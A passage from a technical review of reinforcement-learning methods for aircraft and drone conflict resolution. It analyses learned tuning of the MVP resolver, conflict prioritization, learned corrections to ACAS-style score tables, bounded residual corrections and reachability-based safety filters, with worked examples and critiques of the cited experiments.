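The ablation compares the unfiltered agent, three versions with one head each, and the complete filter. The version with only Head 1, the projection onto safe headings, settled after about 1,000 episodes, while those with only Head 2 or Head 3 needed about 4,000. The complete filter had the best results, with no aircraft losses and about 1% storm violations. With Head 3 alone, storm violations reached 8%, compared with 5% for the unfiltered agent with eight aircraft. This makes sense because Head 3 discourages safe headings that point away from the exit but does nothing about unsafe ones.

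The experiments don't include a version that removes only the Lagrangian term, so they don't show what the constraint contributes. Other recent systems keep aircraft apart without Lagrangian training. Sharifi and colleagues rely on reward penalties alone, and *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* pairs a learned policy with a safety filter at run time. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Pathfinding for Multiple UAVs Facing Abrupt Hazardous Areas*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a problem much like storm rerouting, in which drones must replan when a dangerous area suddenly appears. They enforce safety with a control barrier function, and the drones found a successful path in over 90% of simulations. None of these studies isolates the effect of an expected-cost limit either.

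The other missing run is the filter without the learned agent. The mask already contains the direction to the exit and the unsafe headings, so a simple rule could always propose flying straight to the exit and let Head 1 move the heading to the nearest safe one, without reinforcement learning. Aircraft following this rule might get stuck behind a line of storms or dodge each other repeatedly, and a learned agent might avoid both better. But if they also reached the exit in 99% of cases, the 20,000 training episodes would have added nothing to safety.

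## Reinforcement learning that sets the parameters of a geometric resolver

Pang and colleagues' filter corrects a heading after the network has proposed it. A network can instead set the parameters of a geometric method, which then computes the manoeuvre. *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) presents such a hybrid for drones. Each drone flies the manoeuvre that MVP computes from the predicted closest approach. The network only sets how far ahead MVP looks for conflicts and whether MVP may change heading, speed or altitude.

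Geometric methods usually apply the same settings to every conflict. A long look-ahead time allows small, early manoeuvres but also makes the resolver account for distant aircraft that may never become a problem. A climb resolves a conflict quickly if the other aircraft fly level, but less reliably if they climb too. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the best settings depend on the geometry of the conflict, and that there are too many geometries for experts to write a rule for each.

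### What the network receives and decides

The network learns by soft actor-critic, which trains an actor and a critic, as DDPG does, but adds a bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied. The actor outputs numbers between −1 and 1. The first sets the look-ahead time, from 0 seconds at −1 to 600 seconds at 1. If the scale is linear, an output of zero gives 300 seconds, the fixed setting that Ribeiro and colleagues used for comparison. The other outputs determine whether MVP may change the heading, the speed and, in one of two variants, the altitude. MVP may make each change only if the corresponding output is zero or more.

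The resolver takes the same inputs as the group's purely learned resolver, 19 numbers that describe the drone and its four nearest neighbours. The altitude variant adds the drone's altitude and each neighbour's relative altitude, for a total of 24. Ribeiro and colleagues include the nearest neighbours whether or not they are in conflict, because a harmless aircraft nearby can become dangerous by turning. They limited the number of neighbours to four to keep training manageable.

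The network receives data on only the four nearest drones, but the look-ahead time it sets mostly admits or excludes drones farther away. The training traffic had 576 drones in 144 square nautical miles, so the fourth-nearest was typically about a kilometre away. Two drones approaching head-on, each flying at 15 metres per second, cover that distance in 33 seconds, but the look-ahead time can extend to ten minutes. If the drones are evenly spread and fly in random directions at that speed, only about one in eight of the conflicts within seven minutes involves one of the four nearest.

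### One encounter at several look-ahead times

Suppose a drone flies north at 15 metres per second and two others fly towards it at the same speed. Intruder A is 1,800 metres ahead and would pass 20 metres to the right in 60 seconds. Intruder B is 10,800 metres ahead and would pass 10 metres to the left in six minutes. Both would enter the drone's protected zone, which has a radius of 50 metres.

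With a look-ahead time of 300 seconds, MVP responds only to A. The drone must move another 30 metres to the left within 60 seconds, so MVP adds a leftward speed of 0.5 metres per second, which turns the drone by about 2 degrees.

With 426 seconds, the average that one version of the network chose, the calculation also includes B. To avoid B, the drone must move 40 metres to the right in 360 seconds, or 0.11 metres per second. The velocity changes for A and B add up to 0.39 metres per second to the left. If A flies straight and nothing changes afterwards, the drone passes 43 metres from A and loses separation.

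However, MVP largely corrects this problem by recomputing its manoeuvre. On its new track, the drone would pass B at 130 metres, so B is no longer in conflict at the next update and MVP adds the missing push away from A. Distant intruders also have little influence, because MVP divides each avoidance distance by the time left. An intruder six minutes away can contribute at most 0.14 metres per second. Only several such intruders, all on the same side, could cancel the response to A.

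Short look-ahead times instead delay the avoidance maneuver, so it needs a larger turn. With 30 seconds, MVP responds to neither intruder until half a minute before the drone would lose separation with A, when a turn of less than 4 degrees is still enough. With 5 seconds, the turn grows to 17 degrees, which takes the simulated drone just over a second. With zero, MVP does nothing until the two drones have already lost separation.

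### A reward for the whole airspace

The reward is simple:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a loss of separation occurs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Text extracted from the journal's web version of the article can lose the minus sign, which makes the formula appear to reward losses of separation. The typeset paper and Ribeiro's dissertation both have −1.

The reward counts losses of separation anywhere in the airspace, so, as is usual with shared rewards, it is hard to tell which actions caused them. Ribeiro and colleagues expected this to lengthen training and did not correct for it. They also say the reward depends on the total number of losses, but the formula gives −1 whether one pair or ten pairs lose separation in a step. If the software implements the formula as written, preventing one of two simultaneous losses does not improve the reward.

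The reward leaves out flight time and distance because including them would require deciding how large a detour is as bad as a loss of separation. This is reasonable for an exploratory study, and it avoids the arbitrary weights in the speed-advisory agents' rewards. But early and unnecessary manoeuvres then carry no penalty, so nothing in the reward discourages a long look-ahead time.

The discount factor of 0.99 per step also gives the network little reason to look far ahead. If a step lasts one second, as it did in the group's purely learned resolver, a loss of separation 426 seconds away counts 1.4% as much as an immediate one. The network's preference for long look-ahead times may therefore result more from the missing penalty for manoeuvres than from anything it learned about distant conflicts.

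### Training and tests

Ribeiro and colleagues trained both variants on the same 16 traffic scenarios, each lasting 20 minutes. Without a resolution method, a scenario contained about 1,800 conflicts and 600 losses of separation. Training ran for 150 episodes, so each scenario was used about nine times, and the number of losses stabilised after roughly 90 episodes. The variant with altitude changes reached a similar number of losses with considerably fewer conflicts, because all traffic started at the same altitude and climbing moved a drone away from the other traffic.

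By the end of training, the networks had settled on a few combinations:

| Controls available | Controls used | Share of choices | Average look-ahead time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading and speed | both | 99.7% | 426 s | 40 s |
| Heading, speed and altitude | heading and speed | 46.7% | 512 s | 80 s |
| Heading, speed and altitude | all three | 51.2% | 137 s | 163 s |

When altitude changes were available, the network used horizontal manoeuvres for conflicts far ahead and added a climb or descent for imminent ones.

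The tests used new routes at three densities, with 288, 576 and 863 drones in the air at a time, and three 30-minute scenarios at each density. The baseline was MVP, run on the same scenarios with a fixed look-ahead time of 300 seconds and all available controls switched on. That look-ahead time had worked best in the training scenarios, so it made for a stronger baseline than a default value would.

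The hybrid had fewer losses of separation than fixed MVP at every density, including one 50% higher than in training, where Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to do worse. The remaining losses were slightly more severe, probably because the hybrid had mainly prevented the mild ones. Its drones also had considerably more conflicts, spent more time resolving them, and flew farther and for longer.

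The increase in conflicts came from the additional manoeuvres, which take drones into the paths of others. It didn't come from looking further ahead, because Ribeiro and colleagues counted all conflicts with a 300-second look-ahead time, whatever value the network had chosen. More conflicts don't necessarily mean less safety, since earlier work with MVP found that such secondary conflicts can help by spreading traffic over the available airspace.

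The paper plots these results without stating the counts, and it uses only three scenarios per density, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A real improvement is likely, though, because the direction is the same in all the tests.

### Why the hybrid did better

Ribeiro and colleagues credit the ability to prioritise urgent conflicts and the variety of directions in which drones moved out of a conflict. Both explanations fit the altitude variant, which switched between early horizontal and late vertical manoeuvres, but neither fits the heading-and-speed variant very well. That variant's network used the same two controls 99.7% of the time and rarely chose a look-ahead time below 300 seconds, so it seldom restricted MVP to the urgent conflicts.

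The network's settings were nearly constant. At the training density, again assuming evenly spread drones at 15 metres per second, changing the look-ahead time by 40 seconds adds or removes an intruder in only about one decision in eleven. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the average values in plain MVP and saw no improvement over a look-ahead time of 300 seconds, which suggests that the network had not simply found a better fixed value.

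So if the benefit is more than luck, it must come from the variation around the average look-ahead time. The network may have learned when to look a little further ahead. Or any variation may help, because two drones with different look-ahead times don't start turning at the same moment. Running MVP with random look-ahead times, drawn from the same distribution as the network's choices, would separate these explanations. If the random version did equally well, the benefit would not depend on the network's inputs.

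The altitude variant was compared with a fixed baseline that changed heading, speed and altitude in every conflict, although the group's earlier work had found that horizontal manoeuvres alone were the best fixed choice. Some of the hybrid's advantage may come from climbing in only half of its manoeuvres. A simple rule could imitate this by reserving altitude changes for conflicts less than two or three minutes away.

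### The earlier version from 2020

The group had tried the same idea two years earlier. *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) used DDPG to choose a look-ahead time of up to 300 seconds and one of four combinations of controls. The drone kept each choice for 60 seconds so that its effects had time to appear.

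The network's inputs were four numbers, the counts of intruders in front, behind, to the left and to the right. An intruder ten seconds away counted the same as one four minutes away, so the network couldn't match its look-ahead time to the urgency of a conflict. The 2022 version corrected this for the nearest aircraft by including distances and times.

The 2020 study is most useful for its comparison of three rewards:

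- −1 for each loss of separation
- −1,000 for each loss and −1 for each conflict
- −100 for each loss and −1 for each second in conflict.

The networks penalised for conflicts, or for time in conflict, reduced conflicts and improved during training, but they had more losses of separation than the network penalised only for losses. About 80% of their manoeuvres changed altitude, which spread the traffic over more altitudes and created vertical conflicts in addition to the horizontal ones. These results support the 2022 decision to leave conflicts out of the reward.

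With the losses-only reward, almost 99% of the network's decisions led to no loss, so the network received little information and did not improve significantly during training. In its best episode, it chose heading and speed changes about 99% of the time, with a look-ahead time of almost 300 seconds, which is nearly the same as the fixed setting it was compared with.

Even so, this network had fewer losses than fixed MVP in tests at low and medium density, with the largest improvement at the density it had trained on. At high density, with only 22% more drones than in training, it had more losses than fixed MVP.

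The 2022 hybrid kept its advantage with 50% more traffic. It may generalise better than the 2020 version, or it may never have faced traffic as difficult. The protected zone had a radius of 400 metres in 2020 but only 50 metres in 2022. How often a drone meets others depends on the number of drones per square mile multiplied by this radius. By that measure, the densest traffic in 2022 produced fewer encounters than the lightest traffic in 2020.

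### Learning which intruders to ignore

A look-ahead time excludes intruders based only on how soon the conflict would occur. In the Delft master's thesis *Conflict Prioritization with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuppen trained a network to include or exclude each intruder separately. The geometric method was the solution space diagram, which overlays the velocity obstacles of all intruders on the velocities the aircraft can fly. The method then picks the conflict-free velocity closest to the current one.

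In dense traffic, the obstacles can cover nearly all the velocities available to an aircraft. Cuppen gives an example with three intruders in which the closest free velocity requires a turn of almost 180 degrees, and the aircraft loses separation while turning. If the aircraft ignores one of the intruders, it can fly straight on while that intruder manoeuvres to resolve the conflict. This outcome is better, but it relies on the other aircraft to act and so gives up the redundancy that MVP has.

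Every two seconds, the network selected which of ten intruders to include. Cuppen trained it on 20 scenarios of four and a half minutes, each with 11 airliners in a small area. On those same scenarios, losses of separation fell from 46 to 12, while conflicts rose from 744 to 789. The network did poorly in unfamiliar conflicts, and in some training cases it had apparently memorised what worked, such as giving priority to the most distant intruder.

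Cuppen therefore discarded the network and looked for patterns in its decisions that made sense beyond a single scenario. The result was a short set of rules:

1. Include every aircraft that is in conflict.
2. Add the nearest other aircraft until there are ten.
3. Remove an aircraft if it is more than 30 nautical miles away, will pass at more than 15 miles, and is more than 125 seconds from its closest approach.

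Cuppen's rules keep the network's harmless simplifications but not its risky ones. In one scenario, the network mostly ignored an aircraft in conflict for the first 36 seconds. The rules would have included that aircraft, because they leave out only aircraft that are not in conflict, unless more than ten are in conflict at once.

In larger simulations with 30, 50 and 70 airliners, the rules clearly reduced losses of separation at the two higher densities and shortened flights compared with the unmodified diagram. They made little difference at the lowest density. MVP, which involves no learning, had fewer and less severe losses of separation than either version at every density.

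The thesis doesn't show that the network was necessary. Without 470 million training steps, an engineer could have proposed giving priority to aircraft in conflict and then to the nearest ones. Still, the procedure has a practical advantage over the other hybrids, because the final system contains no network and anyone can inspect its rules.

### What the hierarchy protects

When MVP computes every manoeuvre, even an untrained network can't turn the aircraft towards a single intruder. Training also starts from MVP's performance, whereas a network that controls the aircraft directly starts with random manoeuvres. If two drones choose different look-ahead times, so that only one of them reacts at first, MVP can still resolve the conflict because it doesn't need both to manoeuvre.

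For a single intruder that flies straight, MVP will keep the required distance if the look-ahead time leaves room for the manoeuvre and the network has switched on a control that can resolve the conflict. The network can violate the first condition by setting the look-ahead time to zero, and the second by permitting only speed changes in a head-on encounter, where they don't help. The published description includes no rule that prevents the network from switching off all the controls at once, although the trained networks did not do this.

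The danger depends heavily on the aircraft. The simulated drones turn 15 degrees per second, so even a few seconds of warning may be enough. In the earlier example of two airliners meeting head-on, a 34-degree turn would start 41 seconds before the closest approach if the look-ahead time were 20 seconds. The turn alone would take about 21 seconds, and the airliners would pass less than 5 miles apart unless the intruder also turned. Using this hybrid on airliners without restricting the network's range would remove much of its protection.

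Neither hybrid has a minimum look-ahead time, which would fix part of this with few drawbacks. If the software kept the value at or above, for example, 60 seconds for drones, and always allowed heading changes, the network's settings could no longer stop the resolver from responding to an imminent conflict. The heading-and-speed variant rarely chose values below 300 seconds, so the limit would hardly affect it. The altitude variant would lose some of its shortest settings, which might reduce its advantage.

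Long look-ahead times also magnify the effect of sensor errors. For an intruder at 15 metres per second, a track error of one degree shifts the predicted position after 426 seconds by 112 metres, more than twice the radius of the protected zone. Ribeiro and colleagues did not simulate such errors, and they warn that even 300 seconds is too long where intruders' positions and future paths are uncertain. They expect a network trained with these errors to choose shorter times.

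With several intruders, MVP can't guarantee separation, since its avoidance vectors can cancel. Adding a network that sets MVP's parameters may make such cases rarer, but it still provides no guarantee, because the network can't prevent a loss of separation that occurs under every possible setting.

The protection also disappears if the geometry only gives the network information. Ribeiro describes a method by Zhao in which a network receives an image of the velocity obstacles and chooses the manoeuvre itself. The image helped the method cope with more aircraft, but the network can still choose a forbidden velocity. So can a network that first learns to imitate a geometric method and then continues with reinforcement learning, because no geometric rule limits it after training. When Ribeiro's group tried this, the network started with better decisions, but such a start can also keep it close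 to the original method or prevent it from finding new solutions.

There seems to be no direct successor from 2025 or 2026 in which a network sets MVP's parameters. Ribeiro and colleagues planned to test the hybrid with uncertain positions and to apply it to geometric methods with more parameters. Extra parameters would give the network more influence over the manoeuvre, but also more ways to misconfigure the geometric method that is supposed to keep the manoeuvre safe.

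## Learned corrections to an existing collision avoidance system

In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to adapt a collision avoidance system that works well against a single intruder to the crowded airspace that delivery drones and air taxis may bring. A network corrects the score that the existing system gives each possible turn, and the aircraft flies the turn with the highest corrected score. This gives the network more influence than one that only sets MVP's parameters and never picks the manoeuvre itself.

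### How the existing system scores a turn

The existing system resembles ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. As *Policy Compression* explains, engineers can treat collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, optimise it and store the resulting strategy as a table of numbers. Li and colleagues built such a table for aircraft that all fly at the same altitude. Five values describe an encounter with one intruder: its distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. For each combination, the table holds a score for six advisories:

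- a weak turn left or right, at 5 degrees per second
- a strong turn left or right, at 10 degrees per second
- "maintain", which holds the present heading
- "clear of conflict", which leaves the aircraft free to fly towards its destination.

The scores come from a reward with four penalties. With $\rho$ as the distance to the intruder and $\rho_{NMAC}$ as the near-collision threshold of 150 metres,

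$$R(s,a) = -w_\rho\, e^{-(\rho-\rho_{NMAC})/\rho_{NMAC}} - w_a\,\text{turnrate}(a)^2 - w_{NMAC}\,[\rho \le \rho_{NMAC}] - w_{conflict}\,[a \ne \text{clear of conflict}]$$

The terms penalise closeness, sharp turns, near-collisions and alerts. A program then fills the table by value iteration. It repeatedly replaces each score with the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best advisory in the next state, averaged over the states that might follow:

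$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

When the scores stop changing, the advisory with the highest score in each state is the best one against a single intruder, to the extent that the model and the grid are accurate. This step does not use a neural network.

### Why the scores fail with several intruders

As with the model behind a shield, every additional intruder multiplies the number of states, so a table for several intruders at once would be far too large. The system therefore looks up each intruder separately and combines the results. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) had compared several ways of doing this. Li and colleagues used the lowest score for each advisory,

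$$Q_{lo}(s,a) = \min_i Q_i(s_i,a)$$

and chose the advisory for which this lowest score is highest. Earlier studies had found this safer than adding the scores.

The weakness is that each score assumes the aircraft will keep following the solution for that one pair, regardless of any other aircraft, as Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*. A left turn may score well against one intruder because the aircraft can keep turning left, and well against another because it can soon turn back right, but the aircraft can't do both.

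Using the lowest score also makes the system alert more often as the number of intruders grows, because a single threatening intruder is enough to lower the score for flying on. The extra alerts make the aircraft's route more winding, so it meets still more traffic.

### Adding the correction

Bouton and colleagues had proposed adding the output of a neural network, $\delta$, to the combined score. Li and colleagues took a weighted average instead:

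$$Q^*(s,a) \approx (1-w_c)\,Q^*_{lo}(s,a) + w_c\,\delta(s,a;\theta)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the ideal score accounting for all intruders, $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $w_c$ sets how much the correction counts. The paper gives no value for $w_c$.

In an example with invented scores, intruder A approaches from ahead, slightly to the right, and intruder B is farther away on the left. Scores closer to zero are better, and $w_c$ is 0.5.

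| Advisory | Score against A | Score against B | Lowest score | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| Weak right | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Clear of conflict | −0.90 | −0.05 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.95 |

The existing system turns left. The left turn's score against B is only mildly negative because the table assumes that the aircraft will turn back in time, but turning back would take it towards A. A network trained on such situations can learn that the left turn ends badly and correct the scores so that the right turn ranks first.

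Because of the weighted average, Li and colleagues' network would have to output the table's own scores if the table were perfect, whereas Bouton and colleagues' network would only have to output zero. This is why the corrections in the example are as large as the scores. Li and colleagues' network has to learn a full set of scores, which is harder than learning a small adjustment.

### Training

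Li and colleagues trained the network by deep Q-learning in a simulator with one learning aircraft. After each step, the algorithm compares the corrected score of the chosen advisory with the reward received plus the discounted best corrected score in the next state. It then adjusts the network to shrink the difference, while the table stays fixed. (The printed update rule has a minus sign that would enlarge the difference, presumably a misprint.)

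The intruders in training followed the uncorrected system, with some randomness in their choices. They entered the aircraft's 1,000-metre sensing range at angles that matched those in a million encounters from an MIT Lincoln Laboratory traffic model. One version of the network received data on the four closest intruders, and another on the closest intruder in each of four sectors around the aircraft. The description suggests that all aircraft carried the corrected system in the later traffic tests. If so, the intruders in those tests behaved in ways that the network had not been trained on.

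Unlike the table, both versions also received the direction and distance of the destination and a reward that encouraged progress towards it. Any improvement over the table could therefore come from coordinating the response to several intruders or from using the destination information, and the experiments don't separate the two.

### Near-collisions and route lengths

The main test simulated an airspace of 10 by 10 kilometres for 5,000 seconds, with random starting points and destinations. Take-off rates ranged from 5 to 60 flights per square kilometre per hour. Li and colleagues compared the two corrected systems against applying the table to all intruders, applying it only to the closest intruder, and using no system.

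Each cell gives near mid-air collisions in thousandths per flight hour, as printed, followed by the route length relative to a straight line.

| System | 5 flights | 10 flights | 20 flights | 40 flights | 60 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.07 / 1.00 | 16.57 / 1.00 | 30.16 / 1.00 | 57.57 / 1.00 | 85.52 / 1.00 |
| Table, all intruders | 4.83 / 1.11 | 4.92 / 1.11 | 5.35 / 1.21 | 8.18 / 3.09 | 92.32 / 7.69 |
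| Table, closest intruder | 4.97 / 1.09 | 6.17 / 1.10 | 8.35 / 1.14 | 16.25 / 1.25 | 28.97 / 1.30 |
| Corrected, four sectors | 4.45 / 1.10 | 5.77 / 1.11 | 5.82 / 1.18 | 6.45 / 1.42 | 17.85 / 1.56 |
| Corrected, four closest | 2.99 / 1.11 | 4.72 / 1.14 | 4.90 / 1.21 | 5.11 / 1.44 | 17.42 / 1.62 |

The version with the four closest intruders had the lowest near-collision rate at every take-off rate, but its advantage over the table for all intruders is clear only at the lowest and highest take-off rates. At 10 and 20 flights the difference is within the margin of error, and at 40 the table's near-collision rate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 2.74. The reduction in route length at 40 and 60 flights is clear.

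Counting near-collisions per flight hour also makes a system that sends aircraft on long detours look safer than it is, because each flight lasts longer. The advisories change only headings, so flight time should grow with distance. Multiplying the two numbers in a cell therefore gives a rate that can be compared per flight. At 60 flights, this rate is 710 for the table with all intruders, 86 with no system and 28 for the corrected system. By this measure, the densest traffic was about eight times as dangerous with the original system as with no system.

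But much of the improvement at this density doesn't require learning. Ignoring every intruder except the closest cuts the hourly rate from 92 to 29, and the correction lowers it to 17. At 40 flights, the same rule does worse than the full table. Accounting for the two or three closest intruders, or raising the table's penalty for alerts, might have come closer to the corrected system's performance, but Li and colleagues tested neither.

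The absolute rates are hard to believe. For straight flights with random headings, a standard estimate of near-collisions per flight hour is

$$\frac{4}{\pi} \cdot 2R \cdot q \cdot L$$

where $R$ is the 0.15-kilometre threshold, $q$ the take-off rate and $L$ the average flight distance, about 5.2 kilometres here. At 40 flights this gives about 80, or 40 if each pair counts once. The printed rate without any system is 0.058. Without the factor of a thousand it would be 57.57, which fits, so the factor is probably a mistake. The comparisons between systems would still hold, but the best system would then have about five near-collisions in every flight hour at 40 flights, far too many for real operations.

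In a separate stress test, a fixed number of aircraft started in a ring 2,000 to 4,000 metres from a common centre, all pointed at it. The corrected systems again had fewer near-collisions than either version of the table. The closest-intruder rule did very badly with more than two aircraft. Li and colleagues also measured the severity of near-collisions on a scale from 0 at the 150-metre threshold to 1 at contact. The average was 0.33 for the table with all intruders, and 0.17 and 0.20 for the corrected systems.

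### Decision burden and impact on the airspace

Li and colleagues defined two metrics to describe this crowding. They took from *Metrics to characterize dense airspace traffic* (Golding, 2018) the idea that the decision burden on a collision avoidance system depends on how many intruders it handles at once. They express this as an encounter distribution, the shares of encounters with one, two, three or more intruders. They count an airspace as dense when encounters with more than one intruder exceed a chosen threshold, but their paper gives no value for it.

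The impact on the airspace measures how far a system shifts this distribution. If $P_{No}(x)$ is the share of encounters with $x$ intruders when no system is active, and $P_{CAS}(x)$ is the share with the system active, the impact is

$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left| P_{No}(x) - P_{CAS}(x) \right|$$

Suppose 50% of encounters without a system involve one intruder, 30% two and 20% three, and a system changes these shares to 30%, 30% and 40%. The impact is then 0.2, meaning a fifth of the distribution has moved. The impact doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so a system that spread traffic out could have the same impact as one that caused crowding.

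In these simulations, the table with all intruders clearly caused crowding. At 40 flights its impact was 0.31, compared with 0.21 and 0.16 for the corrected systems and 0.06 for the closest-intruder rule. At 5 flights, where more than half of encounters involved a single intruder, no system's impact exceeded 0.04. The corrected systems alert less often than the table with all intruders, which breaks the cycle in which detours lead to more encounters and then to further detours.

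### The case for learning a correction

Learning a change to an existing controller is known as residual learning. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, add a network's output to the controller's action:

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

Setting the network's last layer to zero before training makes the first policy behave exactly like the original controller. The critic is also trained alone for a while, because an untrained critic could push a good controller in the wrong direction. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push a slippery block to a target, but the original controller pushed it off the table. After a million simulator steps, the corrected controller could do the task, while a network trained from scratch for equally long never touched the block. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) also added a learned policy's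 output to that of a hand-engineered controller.

For aircraft, this gives training the same head start as in the MVP hybrid, which also began from a working resolver. A correction of zero also returns the original system. In Li and colleagues' formula, a zero correction multiplies every score by $1-w_c$, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Neither benefit is guaranteed. Bouton and colleagues started with random corrections and warned that these could harm performance during training. Li and colleagues don't describe their starting values. The saving in experience also depends on already having the original system. In a simulated fishery with ten boats, Bouton and colleagues' correction raised the score of an existing rule from 12.6 to 13.9 with 60,000 samples. Networks without the rule reached 13.7 with 160,000 samples, but learning the rule had taken 100,000 samples, so the two approaches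 used the same total.

Li and colleagues left training a system from scratch to future work. Their results therefore show that the corrected system outperforms the table in dense traffic, but not whether the table contributed to that performance.

### What an unlimited correction can undo

Engineers can inspect a fixed table before it is used in flight, and any assurance they gain applies to the advisories the table produces. An unlimited correction removes that assurance because it can make any advisory rank first. In the invented example, if the network wrongly outputs +0.60 for "clear of conflict" instead of −1.00, the corrected score becomes −0.15, the best of the three, and the aircraft continues towards intruder A. Losing that assurance matters more in a collision avoidance system than in a tactical resolver because collision avoidance is supposed to be the last layer.

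*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) similarly argues that letting a learned policy modify a robot's controller weakens the controller's safety guarantees. It describes one attempt to preserve those guarantees by allowing only a linear learned policy, which also limits how much the policy can improve. Bouton and colleagues suggest penalising large corrections during training, but a penalty only makes them less likely and doesn't rule them out.

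A hard bound does exclude them. Suppose the network's output is added to the table's scores and must stay between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The network can reverse the order of two advisories only if their original scores differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the example, it can move the right turn ahead of the left, because they are only 0.1 apart, but it can't select "clear of conflict", which is 0.7 behind. The additive form suits such a bound much better than the weighted average, in which the network has to output full-sized scores.

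The bound limits changes in score, though, and a small change in score can cause a large change in manoeuvre. Reversing the ranking of the two turns in the example changes the turn rate by 10 degrees per second. The bound also prevents the network from correcting large mistakes in the table. If the table wrongly rates the only safe turn far below the others, the network can't raise its score enough for it to be chosen.

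### Bounds on the command

Recent work on bounded corrections is easier to find in robotics and drone control than in aircraft separation. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that, with robot arms, too small a bound leaves the original controller's errors in place, while too large a bound makes training unstable. A bound of 0.3 worked for all three of its tasks. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) also limits the size of the correction, and adjusts how much influence the correction has according to how well the robot is performing.

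The closest aviation example is a fixed-wing drone following a path in wind. Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, leave the autopilot in charge of the control surfaces. A learned supervisor can only change the commands the autopilot receives, and has seven options: no change, 2 metres per second faster or slower, 10 metres higher or lower, or 3 degrees left or right. The changes don't accumulate, so the commanded heading never differs from the planned one by more than 3 degrees. Another rule keeps the commanded speed and altitude within fixed limits.

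In 20 simulated scenarios, the average path error fell from 339 metres with the autopilot alone to 45 metres with the supervisor, but airspeed errors increased. The supervisor kept learning during the tests and came with an additional energy-control program, so the gain isn't due to the learned correction alone.

Iscan and Temiz also filter the seven options by estimated risk, but they call this a filter, not a certificate. The filter still allows an option that fails the tests if it scores at least as well as making no change. In severe wind with large tracking errors, the program skips the filter. The command limits are therefore the only protection that always applies, and they don't take other aircraft into account.

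Even a 3-degree limit would not preserve separation by itself. In the head-on example with the two airliners, MVP turns the ownship 8.6 degrees left to pass at exactly 5 miles. A correction of 3 degrees to the right reduces the turn to 5.6 degrees, and if the intruder flies straight, they pass at about 3.95 miles. MVP would have to aim for about 6 miles to leave room for the worst permitted correction. This would restore the guarantee for a single intruder, under MVP's usual assumptions, but would require larger turns. Allowing only corrections that increase the turn would also restore it, with less extra turning.

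### Checking the corrected advisory

Engineers can check the network's advice instead of limiting the network. Pagetti (2023) describes a project on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, in which neural networks replace the score table and reduce the memory required from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. A safety net takes over where the networks reproduce the table poorly. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* examines how to replace the table this way while preserving safety and providing a means of certification.

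This check works because the table defines the right answer, which makes any disagreement an error. A learned correction is supposed to disagree with the table, so the same check would remove its benefits along with its mistakes.

One compromise would be to switch the correction off whenever only one intruder is in range, since the table covers that situation. Iscan and Temiz do something similar by leaving the command unchanged in calm flight. This might lose part of the improvement, because Li and colleagues' best corrected system had 38% fewer near-collisions than the table at the lowest take-off rate, where most encounters involved a single intruder. With two or more intruders, the correction would still need a check that covers all of them together, such as Mallard's forward simulation. The table can't provide that check, since it did worse than no system in the densest traffic.

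## A reachability-based safety filter for drones and air taxis

Checking a learned command properly requires knowing the positions from which two aircraft can still avoid each other, given how fast they can turn and brake. Reachability analysis computes these positions. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, by Choi, Aloor, Li and colleagues at Berkeley and MIT, presents a system that uses this analysis, called Layered Safe MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning). A neural network steers each aircraft through a series of waypoints. A selection step picks the neighbour that poses the most urgent danger, and a safety filter changes the network's command just enough to keep clear of that neighbour.

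The researchers applied the filter to two aircraft. The Crazyflie is a palm-sized drone that can hover. In these experiments, it flies at up to 1 metre per second and must stay at least 0.5 metres from other drones. The simulated air taxi flies on wings at 60 to 175 knots. It can't stop, and it turns at no more than 5.7 degrees per second.

### Which positions are still safe

Let $s$ be the relative state of two aircraft, meaning their relative position and heading and their speeds. Reachability analysis assigns to each state the value

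$$V(s) = \max_{a_i,\,a_j}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \text{dist}(t)$$

The minimum is the closest approach under a given pair of manoeuvres, and the maximum selects the pair that makes this distance as large as possible. The two aircraft can still avoid a loss of separation if and only if $V(s)$ is at least the required separation $r$.

Suppose two drones fly towards each other along a narrow corridor, each at 0.5 metres per second, and can only speed up or slow down. Each can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, so their closing speed of 1 metre per second can fall to zero in one second. The gap between them shrinks by 0.5 metres in that time, so $V$ is their current distance apart minus 0.5 metres. They have to start braking hard when they are 1 metre apart.

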